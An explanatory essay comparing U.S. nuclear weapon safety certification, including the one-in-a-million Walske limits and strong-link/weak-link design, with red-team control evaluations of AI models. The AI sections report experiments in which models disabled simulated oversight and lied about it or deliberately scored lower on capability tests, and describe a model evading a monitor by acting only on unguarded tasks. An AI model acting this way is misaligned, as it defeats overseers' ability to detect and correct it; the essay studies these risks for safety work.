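# Nuclear weapon safety certification and red-team control evaluations of AI

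## Two ways of showing that a dangerous system is safe

Nuclear weapon safety certification establishes that a nuclear weapon will not explode by accident. In the United States, engineers must meet numerical limits, the best known of which is that an accident must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a nuclear explosion. Red-team control evaluation is a much newer practice from the AI industry. Testers play the part of an AI model working against its developer and try to get past the developer's safeguards.

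Nuclear weapon safety certification and red-team control evaluations of AI both end in a claim that something dangerous is safe enough to keep and use. But an AI model might have a plan, unlike a warhead in a burning aircraft, and this affects how much a good test result can prove.

### Nuclear surety

American officials use the word "surety" for everything that prevents a nuclear weapon from causing harm that no one ordered. The Department of Energy order now in force, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), defines surety as safety, security and use control. Safety covers accidents and honest mistakes. Security keeps thieves and saboteurs away from the weapon. Use control is the set of devices and procedures that let an authorized launch go ahead in time while blocking or delaying any other. The Defense Department also counts reliability as part of surety, according to *A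 Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011) by Donnell, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons.

Two departments share the responsibility. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, designs, builds and dismantles the weapons and transports them to and from the military. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories do the design work. The Department of Defense, which the Energy Department's 2026 orders call by its newer name, the Department of War, has custody of a weapon for most of its life, but only the President can order its use. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter written for the public, traces the current division to a 1983 memorandum in which the two secretaries accepted a joint duty to judge whether the weapons are safe. The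 departments' roles overlap considerably. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026), NNSA has a voting member on the military-led group that reviews the safety of each weapon system, and disputes the two sides cannot settle go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards for nuclear weapons. Two concern mishaps: a weapon in an accident must not produce a nuclear yield, and nobody should arm or release one inadvertently. The other two concern deliberate acts, such as arming a weapon without orders or gaining access to it, physically or digitally. The 2024 reissue made the first substantive change to the standards since 1960, according to an official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program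 Standards*, and was prompted by the growing use of digital technology in the weapons. Weapon surety has therefore always covered deliberate acts, but its well-known probability limits belong to the safety part.

Those limits apply to *premature detonation*, meaning a nuclear explosion of a weapon that has not received the signals for intended use. A modern weapon contains ordinary high explosive packed around a core of fissile material, and the explosive can burn or detonate without starting a significant nuclear reaction. The Department of Energy sets the threshold for a nuclear detonation at a nuclear energy release equal to four pounds of TNT. Donnell counted 32 accidents in which the high explosive detonated or burned or radioactive material escaped, and none produced even a partial nuclear detonation. Bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968 left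 significant contamination, but neither counts as a premature detonation.

Engineers then divide the conditions a weapon may meet into two classes. A *normal environment* is one that planners expect in storage, transport and operation, and in it the weapon must stay both safe and reliable. The Department of Defense's examples are the 10 g force of a missile launch and the shock when a container drops up to two inches. An *abnormal environment* is an accident condition, such as a lightning strike or a fire aboard a ship, in which the weapon must stay safe but need not work afterwards. A force of 10 g would be alarming on the back of a truck but is normal for a missile warhead because every launch produces it, so severity alone does not determine the class. The Energy Department uses the same two terms for work in its own plants, where an abnormal environment is one that nobody expects during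 the operation.

These definitions rest on a requirement that weapon designers call "always/never". According to a Sandia National Laboratories briefing, the weapons "must always work if authorized" by the President and must never work otherwise. The two requirements conflict, because any part added to stop an unwanted explosion could also fail during a wanted one. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that in the late 1950s Sandia's engineers wanted an extra sensing switch on missile warheads, and the Army resisted, arguing that it would hurt reliability. Weaver also describes the opposite problem. Some early bombs had switches that closed when they sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a real drop, but a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft, as one did over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, goes through much the same accelerations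 and pressures.

The demand for "never" also makes safety a different discipline from reliability. Reliability engineers study whether the parts will work, while safety engineers study how they will fail and prefer features that protect the weapon passively, without anyone intervening. Even so, "never" is an aim, and the Department of Energy concedes in its order that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can give. This is one reason to work with very small probabilities instead of zero.

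### A model that might work against its developer

The AI models behind chatbots and coding agents are programs whose behavior comes mostly from training on examples and feedback. Developers do not write this behavior line by line and cannot fully predict it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways training can go wrong.

Training can go wrong when developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but didn't make the answers correct more often. Training can also go wrong when the reward is right but the model learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

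Neither experiment shows a model plotting. The worry is what a much more capable model would do if it acquired an unintended aim and could also work out that its developers would stop it. In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. That instruction practically invites such behavior, so the result is better evidence of what models can do than of what they would do unprompted. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability when told that a high score would bring restrictions. Bengio and colleagues call the examples of deception relatively simple, and they report that experts disagree sharply about whether humans could ever lose control of such systems, with some considering it implausible and others thinking it could end in human extinction.

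A developer can plan for the possibility without settling that dispute, because nobody can yet rule it out from training records or from good behavior in tests. A deceptive model would behave well in tests too.

A *misaligned model* is an AI model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A *control evaluation* tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would hold if the model tried to defeat them. The safeguards might include a second program that monitors the model's actions, or limits on what the model can access. A *red team* is a group of people or models whose job is to make a system fail. In a control evaluation, the red team acts as a misaligned model would.

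A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The idea predates its application to AI. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) count six British industries that use it. Nuclear weapon designers have a closely related document, which Donnell calls the Nuclear Safety Specification, that explains how a particular design meets its safety requirements.

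Clymer and colleagues also sort the arguments that an AI developer could use in a safety case. The developer might argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, or that it could cause one but is trustworthy and would not. Control evaluations support a different argument, that the model could not cause a catastrophe *given the safeguards in place*. To be conservative, a developer making this argument assumes that some models will follow the best harmful strategy available to them. A red team then tries to list those strategies and show that the safeguards stop all of them.

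A control evaluation doesn't require the developer to determine the model's real aims, but the safety argument depends on the red team's list of attack strategies. If the model could think of a strategy that the red team missed, the safeguards may never have been tested against the attack it would actually use.

### An average, a bound and a worst case

"The risk" can mean three different numbers, and most confusion about the two fields comes from mistaking one for another. The example of a house with twenty windows is enough to show how they differ.

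Suppose that nineteen of the twenty window latches hold against anything and one is broken, so that its window opens at a push. On a stormy night, each gust hits one window at random, so it has a 5% chance of blowing a window open. This is a failure rate averaged over conditions, with harmless and harmful gusts weighted by how often they occur.

The owner does not know how many latches are broken, but a locksmith replaced eighteen of them last month, and the owner has good reason to trust those eighteen. At most two can be bad, so the rate is at most 10%. The true rate may be lower, but this upper bound is useful because the owner can defend it from knowledge of the latches, without knowing the true rate or counting gusts.

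Now suppose a burglar tries each window in turn. The burglar is certain to get in, even though no latch has changed, the average over gusts is still 5%, and the owner's bound of 10% is still correct. The burglar's chance of success is the *worst case*, the highest probability of harm over all the strategies open to an opponent.

Let $p(s)$ be how often condition $s$ occurs and $f(s)$ the chance of failure when it does. The average rate is $A = \sum_s p(s)\,f(s)$, an upper bound is any number $B$ known to be at least $A$, and the worst case is $W = \max_s f(s)$. The worst case can never be lower than the average. A bound on the average also limits the chance of failure in each condition, because $p(s)\,f(s)$ cannot exceed $B$, and so $f(s)$ cannot exceed $B/p(s)$. For the house, this limit is 0.10 divided by 0.05, which is 2, and it rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. If the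 owner could have defended a bound of 1%, each window's chance of opening would have been at most 20%. So a bound on the average limits what an opponent can achieve only when it is small compared with how often the rarest condition occurs, and a clever opponent will look for conditions that almost never arise by chance.

Weapon engineers do more than average over accidents. Donnell advises assuming that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur in a single accident, possibly in the worst order. The engineers choose this physical worst case as a precaution, but where a real fire burns does not depend on where the weapon's protection is thinnest.

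A red team is like a friend whom a homeowner asks to try to break in. If the friend gets in through a window, the homeowner knows that the worst case is at least that bad. If the friend fails, the homeowner learns much less, because a burglar might be more thorough. Successful attacks set a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, but an upper bound requires a further argument that the friend was as thorough as a burglar would be.

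An AI model that chooses its actions in light of the safeguards around it is, in this sense, a strategic system. Can a red team's results bound the worst case of such a system, as weapon certification bounds the probability of an accident? Sandia's engineers say that the bound for weapons does not come from testing alone. "It is impossible to test-in safety", Donnell writes, and Weaver describes claims of one in a million that rest on design principles, supported by only limited non-nuclear tests. A fair comparison is therefore between a red team's results and a whole engineering argument that includes tests.

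## What the one-in-a-million requirement says

The one-in-a-million figure comes from a letter dated March 14, 1968. Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, a Defense Department body that set requirements for nuclear weapons, and wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's forerunner, with numerical limits on premature detonation. Weapon engineers still call these limits the Walske criteria. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces the version for bombs, which has two main limits:

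- In normal environments, the probability of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) over the bomb's lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million ($10^{-6}$) per exposure or accident.

Both limits apply until the bomb receives its pre-arm signal, which must arrive before anything can arm or fire it. They cover detonations caused by malfunctioning components while the bomb is receiving only specified signals, such as those for monitoring. Missile warheads have the same two limits, but theirs apply until launch because the warhead's pre-arm signal was the acceleration of the launch, as Wolfgang explains in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012).

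Much looser limits apply later. Once a bomb has received its pre-arm signal, the permitted chance of a detonation that endangers the aircraft is one in 1,000. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) allows one in 10,000 for a warhead between launch and its final arming signal.

Another criterion applies if the high explosive starts to detonate at a single point, as it might in a crash or fire. The probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must then be no more than one in a million. Engineers call a weapon that meets this limit *one-point safe*. Weaver attributes this criterion to Walske as well, but Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) already used both the term and the four-pound threshold. Some weapons of that period were one-point safe only while a mechanical safing device was in place. If the device operated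 too early, a detonation at one point could produce an unacceptable yield. Today's rules require weapons to be one-point safe without any safing device.

The numbers are the same today. The Defense Department's manual, last amended in 2021, keeps Walske's wording almost intact, and the department left its existing manuals in force when it reissued its surety standards in 2024. The Department of Energy's order of August 2026 repeats all three limits but doesn't mention component malfunctions, so on their face its limits are broader. The order also refers to "credible" accidents, while Walske referred to the accident conditions described in each weapon's planning documents.

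Somebody has to decide which accidents the one-in-a-million requirement covers. In 1964 a bomber caught fire in an accident on an icy runway in Indiana, exposing the bombs aboard to extreme cold and then intense heat. According to Wolfgang, the designers had not anticipated that combination.

### The figures it replaced

Officials in the 1950s had many numbers, but they measured different things. In 1955 an Army office studied the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years and worked out how large a nuclear explosion would have done similar harm. The office reasoned that because the country had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) adopted these rates and tried to convert them into limits for individual weapons.

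The reasoning has obvious problems. The 1957 study itself noted that people treat an earthquake as unavoidable but would probably blame the military and scientists for a nuclear accident. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman checked the arithmetic. The Army office had accepted a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for the largest hydrogen bombs. At that rate, one explosion would have to kill 50 million people, roughly a third of the population at the time, for expected deaths to match an assumed natural disaster toll of about 500 Americans a year. Hellman thought the 50 million figure ridiculously high and suspected sloppy work.

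To get from a national rate to a limit for one weapon, the 1957 study needed the acceptable number of explosions per year, $a$, the life of a weapon in years, $L$, and the number of weapons in the stockpile, $n$. The limit per weapon was then

$$P = \frac{aL}{n}.$$

This makes the safety requirement depend on the size of the stockpile, which is odd because designers don't decide how many weapons the country builds. If the military doubled the number, each weapon would have to become twice as safe.

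The study recommended a design goal of a one-in-10-million chance of premature detonation per weapon over its stockpile life, from all causes. For component failures alone, it recommended one in 100 million, based on a guess that human error would cause about ten times as many premature detonations as failing parts. Walske's limit for normal environments is ten times stricter than the component-failure goal.

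The study also collected the requirements that the military had already written for particular weapons, and complained that they were inconsistent. Here are some of the figures in circulation, from that study and from Weaver's account of the period:

| Probability | Event | Period or exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidental explosion of any weapon above 10 megatons | One year |
| 1 in 125 | Accidental explosion of any weapon of 1 to 10 kilotons | One year |
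| 1 in 10 million | Explosion of one particular weapon kept in storage | Its lifetime |
| 1 in 5 | Explosion of a hydrogen bomb, with weapons loaded on aircraft | Ten years |
| 1 in 200,000 | Explosion of one warhead in storage or handling, leaving out human error and fire | None given |
| 1 in 1 million | Explosion of one warhead | One fire |

For atomic bombs loaded on aircraft, the figure that Weaver reports for a decade was 100%.

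Ranking these figures by strictness requires more information. If the country has 10,000 weapons, each with a ten-year life, a limit of one in 10 million per weapon lifetime allows about a one in 10,000 chance per year of an explosion somewhere in the stockpile. That is ten times higher than the acceptable rate for the largest hydrogen bombs and 80 times lower than the acceptable rate for small atomic bombs. Even a figure in the right unit can omit the period it covers. The 1957 study calculated a 60% "assurance" of no accidental explosion among the smallest weapons and rejected it as too low, but never specified the period. Hellman credits a colleague, Richard Duda, with working out that it was ten years.

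By the late 1960s the agencies also disagreed about whether to include the probability of the accident itself. Weaver writes that some assumed an accident had happened and asked how likely a nuclear yield was. Others multiplied that likelihood by the probability of the accident, which gives a much smaller number for the same weapon. It was often unclear whether a stated probability covered one weapon or all weapons, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime, so nobody could be sure which designs met their requirements.

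Walske's letter settled these questions. Its limits are per weapon. The limit for normal environments covers a lifetime, and the limit for abnormal environments assumes an accident has already happened. The 1957 collection had already included a limit of this second kind for a warhead in a fire, but Walske made it the general rule.

### Why the limit assumes an accident

A designer can change how a weapon responds to a fire but can't change how often bombers crash. The 1957 study had made a similar point about human error and faults elsewhere in a weapon system, arguing that it is unreasonable to hold designers to a number that depends on causes they barely know and cannot control. If the limit included the chance of a crash, the same bomb might also pass or fail depending on how much the Air Force flew that year.

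The conditional limit is also harder to meet through optimistic estimates, because designers can't offset a weak design by multiplying in a low probability of an accident. Weaver calls the conditional approach the conservative one, and writes that a properly designed weapon should meet the limit "regardless of the accident type encountered". On this reading, the limit is stricter than a cap on the average over accidents. In the notation of the house with twenty windows, $f(s)$ must be at most $10^{-6}$ for every credible accident $s$, including the rare ones.

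The yearly risk still depends on how many accidents happen:

$$\text{expected detonations per year} = \text{weapons exposed per year} \times P(\text{detonation} \mid \text{accident}).$$

Wolfgang counts 32 nuclear weapon accidents in American history, and his source covers 1950 to 1980, so the rate was about one a year. If one accident a year involved one modern weapon that only just met the limit, the risk of a nuclear detonation from accidents would be one in a million per year. Normal environments would add about one in six million per year if 5,000 weapons each had a 30-year life and a lifetime risk of one in a billion.

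Now suppose the military resumes round-the-clock flights of armed bombers, and ten crash each year, each carrying four bombs, as the bombers at Palomares and Thule did. That exposes 40 weapons a year to accidents and raises the risk to 40 in a million, or one in 25,000. The risk is 40 times what it was, although every bomb still meets the requirement.

Controlling the number of accidents is therefore a separate job. The Defense Department's manual forbids deliberately exposing a weapon to an abnormal environment, except in an emergency, and assigns the Defense Threat Reduction Agency to estimate how likely credible accidents are. The most effective measure may have been ending airborne alert flights, which the military did the day after the crash at Thule. This reduced the weapons' exposure to accidents without changing the weapons themselves.

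The limit is the same for warheads of any yield, whereas the 1955 rates became stricter as the yield rose. It also doesn't cover the scattering of plutonium, for which the Energy Department requires protective design features but sets no probability. There is no equivalent limit for deliberate acts.

### A limit of the same form for AI

An AI requirement modeled on Walske's would set a maximum probability for some harmful event, per unit of exposure, given some condition. Each of these four terms is harder to specify for an AI than for a bomb.

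The event needs a threshold as definite as four pounds of TNT. "Catastrophe" is too vague, because two reviewers could disagree about whether the same incident was one. A developer could define the threshold by deaths or financial losses, or could choose an earlier step that is easier to recognize, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company. An earlier step is easier to test for, but it requires separate arguments about how often it would lead to harm and about harms that could occur without it.

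The unit of exposure can change the meaning of a limit by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a model performs 10 million tasks a day. A limit of one in a million per task would permit ten harmful events a day. A limit of one in a million per year for the whole deployment would require an average risk per task of about $3 \times 10^{-16}$. A press release could describe either limit as "one in a million". The same confusion arose over nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and it would be worse for AI because a popular model performs far more tasks than the number of warheads that ever existed.

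The obvious candidate for the condition is "given that the model is trying to cause harm". Like "given the accident", it separates the strength of the safeguards from the chance that anyone will need them, so a developer who is optimistic about its model's aims can't use that optimism to excuse weak safeguards. Developers would then use training to reduce the chance that a model has harmful aims, much as the Air Force was responsible for reducing crashes.

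The comparison fails in three ways. First, the Air Force knows when a bomber has crashed, so it can multiply a conditional probability by the number of accidents. A developer may not know that a model has tried to subvert its controls, particularly if the attempt succeeded, and so may have no frequency to multiply by.

Timing is a more serious problem, because a model can look for the weak point, as the burglar can and a crash cannot. If a monitor catches every harmful action except on one task in a thousand, a red team that attacks randomly chosen tasks will succeed once in a thousand attempts. A model that can recognize the unguarded tasks, and acts only on those, will succeed every time. The formula "chance of trying times chance of success given trying" is still correct for this model, but its chance of success is 1, not the 0.001 that the red team measured. To be useful, the condition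 would have to be "given that the model is trying, by the best strategy available to it", which makes the chance of success the worst case, $W$.

Trying is also a lasting state, whereas an accident is an event that ends. A model with a harmful aim might have it on every task and in every copy. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and the model can make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

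$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

If instead the developer notices the first failed attempt and shuts down every copy, the total probability stays near one in a thousand. So a limit per attempt is not very informative by itself. The natural unit under this condition is a whole deployment, and the requirement would have to specify what the developer does after catching the model once.

"Given that the model is trying" can therefore replace "given the accident", but only if it specifies the strategy, the period and the developer's response.

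Somebody would also have to choose the number. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, found that legislatures, regulators and international bodies had not yet agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. In their view, AI companies and safety organizations had set their own tolerances instead. The paper describes the situation in early 2025, so it does not cover any numerical limit that a developer or regulator may have adopted later.

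Khlaaf and West want elected representatives and regulators to set the thresholds, and they cite nuclear technology as a precedent for setting them through public deliberation. They draw mainly on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. The weapon limits fit that precedent poorly, because the 1957 study was secret and the limits that replaced its figures came in a letter from one official to another. The new limits' precision was an improvement, but it doesn't show that the public had accepted the risk.

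A regulator could also begin without a numerical limit. For work on nuclear explosives in its own plants, the Department of Energy requires two independent measures to stop each credible path to an unintended detonation, in case one fails. An AI regulator could write a similar rule before anyone knew how to estimate a probability, although it would still need a list of credible paths.

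## How designers argue for probabilities too small to measure

Walske's letter set limits but gave engineers no method for showing that a weapon met them. Sandia formed a safety department in 1968, and Weaver recounts that its engineers soon gave up estimating the probabilities with the methods they had. Too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistics, and nobody knew how the existing safety devices would behave in every possible crash or fire. A near miss in 1961 and a series of tests on burned components had also convinced the engineers that the existing designs did not behave predictably in accidents. So they set out to redesign the weapons so that their behavior in an accident would be easy to predict.

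### Goldsboro and the burned circuit boards

Early American bombs were fairly safe in a crash because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosive until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the two together at the factory. Only switches and similar devices then kept a sealed bomb from producing a nuclear explosion.

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One broke apart when it hit the ground, and the other came down under its parachute with little damage. The second bomb would have been 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

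Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, analyzed the accident in a 1969 memo. The bomb that landed by parachute had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of them. The fourth, a ready/safe switch still in its "safe" position, kept the firing signal from the explosives. Jones concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *final switch goldsboro 1961* (2013) explains that Jones was reviewing a popular account of the accident and corrected several of its errors, including an exaggerated yield.

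Three of the four safeguards failed together because the fall resembled a real drop and affected several devices at once. An engineer who gave each mechanism a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, and multiplied those chances as if the failures were independent, would have expected those three to fail together once in a billion accidents, but it happened within a few years of the first sealed weapons.

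The ready/safe switch that held was not very reliable either. On many weapons, a small motor turned this switch when it received 28 volts from the aircraft, so a loose wire could turn it even though only a crew member was supposed to. When Sandia's managers promoted another safety device as a "goofproofer", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive. Donnell counts 25 ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981, through equipment malfunction or human error.

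Designers had also assumed that damage would make a weapon harmless. Donnell writes that they expected soldered joints to come apart and a short circuit to ground to leave the weapon a dud. Sandia's new safety department tested wiring, circuit boards and switches in accident conditions, and the results shocked even the safety engineers. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Circuit boards could melt and connect circuits they were supposed to keep separate, and an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. Electricity from elsewhere in the weapon could then reach the circuits that charge it for firing.

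The department put the evidence in a "burned board room" and showed it to Sandia's management and visiting defense officials, and within two years Sandia had a new plan. The burned boards showed that nobody could defend any probability of detonation for the old designs, because a charred board might leave a circuit open or closed depending on details that no engineer could know in advance.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

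Sandia called the new plan Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS. An early version appears in Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972). Sandia's engineers wanted safety to depend on a smaller part of the weapon and to rely less on precise descriptions of accidents. They organized the design around three principles.

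*Isolation* means keeping energy that could set off the weapon away from the parts that would use it. Designers put the detonators and their firing circuits in an *exclusion region*, a space enclosed by strong metal barriers that keep out electricity. The barriers need an opening for authorized arming signals. Designers cover it with a *strong link*, a switch that blocks arming energy until it receives a specific coded signal and is built to stay safe in accidents.

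*Incompatibility* means choosing signals that an accident will not produce. Wolfgang's example is 440-volt three-phase power, which designers avoid because commercial power lines carry it. The old ready/safe switches broke this rule because they responded to ordinary direct current, which is present throughout an aircraft. A strong link instead requires a *unique signal*, a pattern made of two kinds of event. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) gives an example with 24 events, which allow about 17 million patterns.

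The chance that an accident produces the right pattern is not necessarily one in 17 million, because accidents do not generate patterns at random. A vibrating contact or an alternating current tends to repeat itself, so engineers choose patterns without such regularities. They also keep the pattern out of the weapon until the crew deliberately arms it, so that no internal fault can release it. A strong link that receives a wrong pattern locks permanently. The pattern doesn't have to be secret, because its purpose is to guard against accidental matches.

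*Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a report for a committee of the House of Representatives, describes the system's two strong links. The intent strong link responds to a coded input from a human operator, and the trajectory strong link responds to conditions that match the weapon's proper flight path. The fall at Goldsboro resembled a flight path fairly closely, but it could hardly have produced an operator's code.

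No barrier survives every fire, so *inoperability* requires that the weapon permanently stop working before its barriers fail. Designers achieve this with a *weak link*, a part needed for detonation that they build to fail first in an accident. It can be a capacitor that the firing circuit needs anyway, which avoids the usual loss of reliability. Wolfgang compares a weak link to the small tube in a sprinkler head, which must melt long before the steel around it.

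### A fire, step by step

Wolfgang describes a road accident in which a live power line falls on the weapon and the vehicle's fuel then catches fire. In Donnell's illustrative figures for such a fire, the weak link, a capacitor, fails at 300°F and the strong link at 1,100°F. Together, the examples show how protection passes from the strong link, which blocks the power line's current, to the weak link, which disables the weapon by failing before the strong link does.

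1. The crash destroys the simple on/off switch that adds protection during normal handling. The barriers and both strong links survive and keep the power line's current out of the exclusion region. The weapon could still work, so its safety depends entirely on isolation.
2. The fire starts to heat the inside of the weapon. Below 300°F, nothing changes.
3. At 300°F the capacitor fails. The weapon can no longer fire, even if current reaches the exclusion region. The strong links are still holding too.
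4. At 1,100°F the strong links may give way and let current in, but the firing circuit has no working capacitor.

The danger is that the strong links fail before the capacitor does. Engineers call this contest the thermal race, and Wolfgang likens it to a race between a steel lock and an ice cream bar. The capacitor fails at a temperature 800 degrees lower than the strong links do, but a fire may not heat both parts equally. If flames reach only one side of the weapon, a strong link might be hot while the capacitor is still cool, which is why Donnell's example assumes the worst-case directional fire. Designers therefore place the two close together, so the strong link could fail first only if it reached 1,100°F while the capacitor right next to it was still below 300°F.

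The capacitor must also fail permanently. If it recovered as it cooled after a fire, the weapon could have a working firing circuit behind a ruined strong link.

Donnell warns that the most severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous. A fire that engulfs the whole weapon, for example, destroys the capacitor quickly.

### Accidents that nobody listed

None of those steps depended on what was burning, whether jet fuel, rocket propellant or a warehouse. Donnell calls this property "assured safety", meaning that the design is safe in any accident, including those the designers never considered.

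The designers divide all fires into two cases. If the weak link has reached 300°F, the weapon is inoperable. If it has not, the strong link beside it is still well below 1,100°F and blocks the current. The designers therefore don't have to list the possible fires or estimate how often each occurs.

This is possible because a melting point is a property of the material, so a part made of that material will melt at the same temperature whatever heats it. Donnell calls such properties "first principles" and includes electrical conductivity and tensile strength. An engineer can identify the property that matters, test it, and check that the factory used the right material. Nobody could do this for the old circuit boards, because their behavior depended on how they happened to burn.

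Engineers also avoid having to list endless kinds of accident by starting from the explosive, since only a few kinds of energy can fire a detonator. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) describes this "inside out" method. Designers take the simplest set of parts that could cause harm and ask what kinds of energy could set it off and how that energy could get there. They then add the next part and ask again, until they have covered the whole weapon.

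The argument can still fail, because it assumes that the two links stay close together after the crash and that heat is the threat to the barriers. A crushing impact could tear the barriers open while the capacitor is cool. Weaver notes that ENDS encourages designers to add weak links that fail under impact or crushing.

Some accidents bypass the electrical system. Brewer calls direct initiation of the high explosive the "back door", and strong links are of little use against it. The one-point safety requirement covers part of this danger, but engineers rely on calculations to judge what the explosive would do. Drell and colleagues reported that new three-dimensional calculations showed the older two-dimensional ones were inadequate and in some cases misleading. For some warheads in the stockpile, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed. Assured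 safety can therefore cover an unforeseen accident, as long as engineers understand the mechanism by which it threatens the weapon.

### One in a thousand, twice

The physical argument explains why a weapon should be safe, but it doesn't show that the weapon meets Walske's numerical limit. Engineers could try to build a single safety device that fails less than once in a million accidents, but they would have trouble showing that they had succeeded. Wolfgang estimates that the tests would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than anyone would make for the weapons.

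Instead, they build two subsystems and argue that each fails in at most one accident in a thousand. Drell and colleagues thought that analysis and tests supported this figure for a single strong link over a very broad range of accidents. If $A$ and $B$ are the failures of the two subsystems, the probability that both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

If the failures are independent, $P(B \mid A)$ equals $P(B)$, and the joint probability is $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$. A third subsystem, intended for normal environments, lowers the probability in those environments to one in a billion. Designers assume an accident may destroy the third subsystem, so they do not count it toward the accident limit.

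The formula requires the subsystems to be independent, so one must still work 999 times out of 1,000 in accidents that have already defeated the other. Those accidents are probably severe, which would make the remaining subsystem more likely to fail too.

In a *common-cause failure*, one event defeats several safeguards at once. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, gives the example of a lightning strike that shorts one part, burns a second, melts a third and drives a fourth into an unsafe position. Because the parts fail in different ways, a designer who only made sure that they were not identical could miss their shared cause.

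Suppose that 1% of each subsystem's failures come from a cause that defeats both, and that the other 99% are independent. The 1% is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement. The probability that both fail is then

$$0.01 \times 10^{-3} + (0.99 \times 10^{-3})^2 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

This is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the limit. The shared cause accounts for about ten-elevenths of it. Other assumptions give these results:

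| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both subsystems fail | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | About 2 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 1% | About 11 in 1,000,000 | 11 |
| 10% | About 101 in 1,000,000 | 101 |

A third subsystem would hardly help if the same cause could defeat it too, because the shared failures would still contribute ten in a million. Improving each subsystem would help. With 1% of failures still shared, the pair would be back within the limit if each subsystem failed in only about one in 10,000 accidents.

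Two subsystems can also fail together more often than the multiplication predicts even when neither affects the other and no single blow breaks both. Suppose 99% of accidents are harmless to the strong links, while in the remaining 1% each link has a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the other. Averaged over all accidents, each link fails once in a thousand, but both fail together with probability $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit. The one-in-a-thousand figure must therefore hold in each kind of accident, not just on average. Brewer similarly tells analysts to justify independence separately for different environments.

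Multiplying probabilities also doesn't help late in the fire, because once both strong links have softened, Wolfgang's simplified weapon depends on the weak link alone for the whole one-in-a-million assurance. The case for that figure rests on the gap between the temperatures at which the weak link and the strong links fail. Real designs can be more elaborate, and Weaver describes several sets of strong links, weak links and barriers nested inside one another.

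### Defending independence

Brewer accepts that whether a nuclear weapon's subsystems are independent is a matter of judgment, because the data are sparse, unlike the data for textbook examples such as coin tosses. He wants that judgment to rest on differences in how the subsystems function and when they operate, and on what physically separates them.

The intent and trajectory strong links differ in function because they respond to different things. Brewer illustrates a difference in timing with two imagined interlocks. One takes ten seconds to operate, so a brief jolt cannot release it. The other locks again unless something operates it within 300 milliseconds, so a steady push should not release it. Designers can also separate subsystems with distance or a barrier, use different materials, assign the subsystems to different teams, and have reviewers search for connections that both teams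 missed.

Brewer suggests checking whether designers would have to modify one safety feature or both if they changed the signal that enables them. If both, the features may have something in common that could let an accident defeat both.

Such checks can find a common cause but cannot rule one out. Direct measurement would take far too many tests. If one failure in a thousand had a common cause, and each subsystem failed once in a thousand tests, engineers would need about a million tests to see one example. Even so small a share would double the probability of a joint failure, as the table shows.

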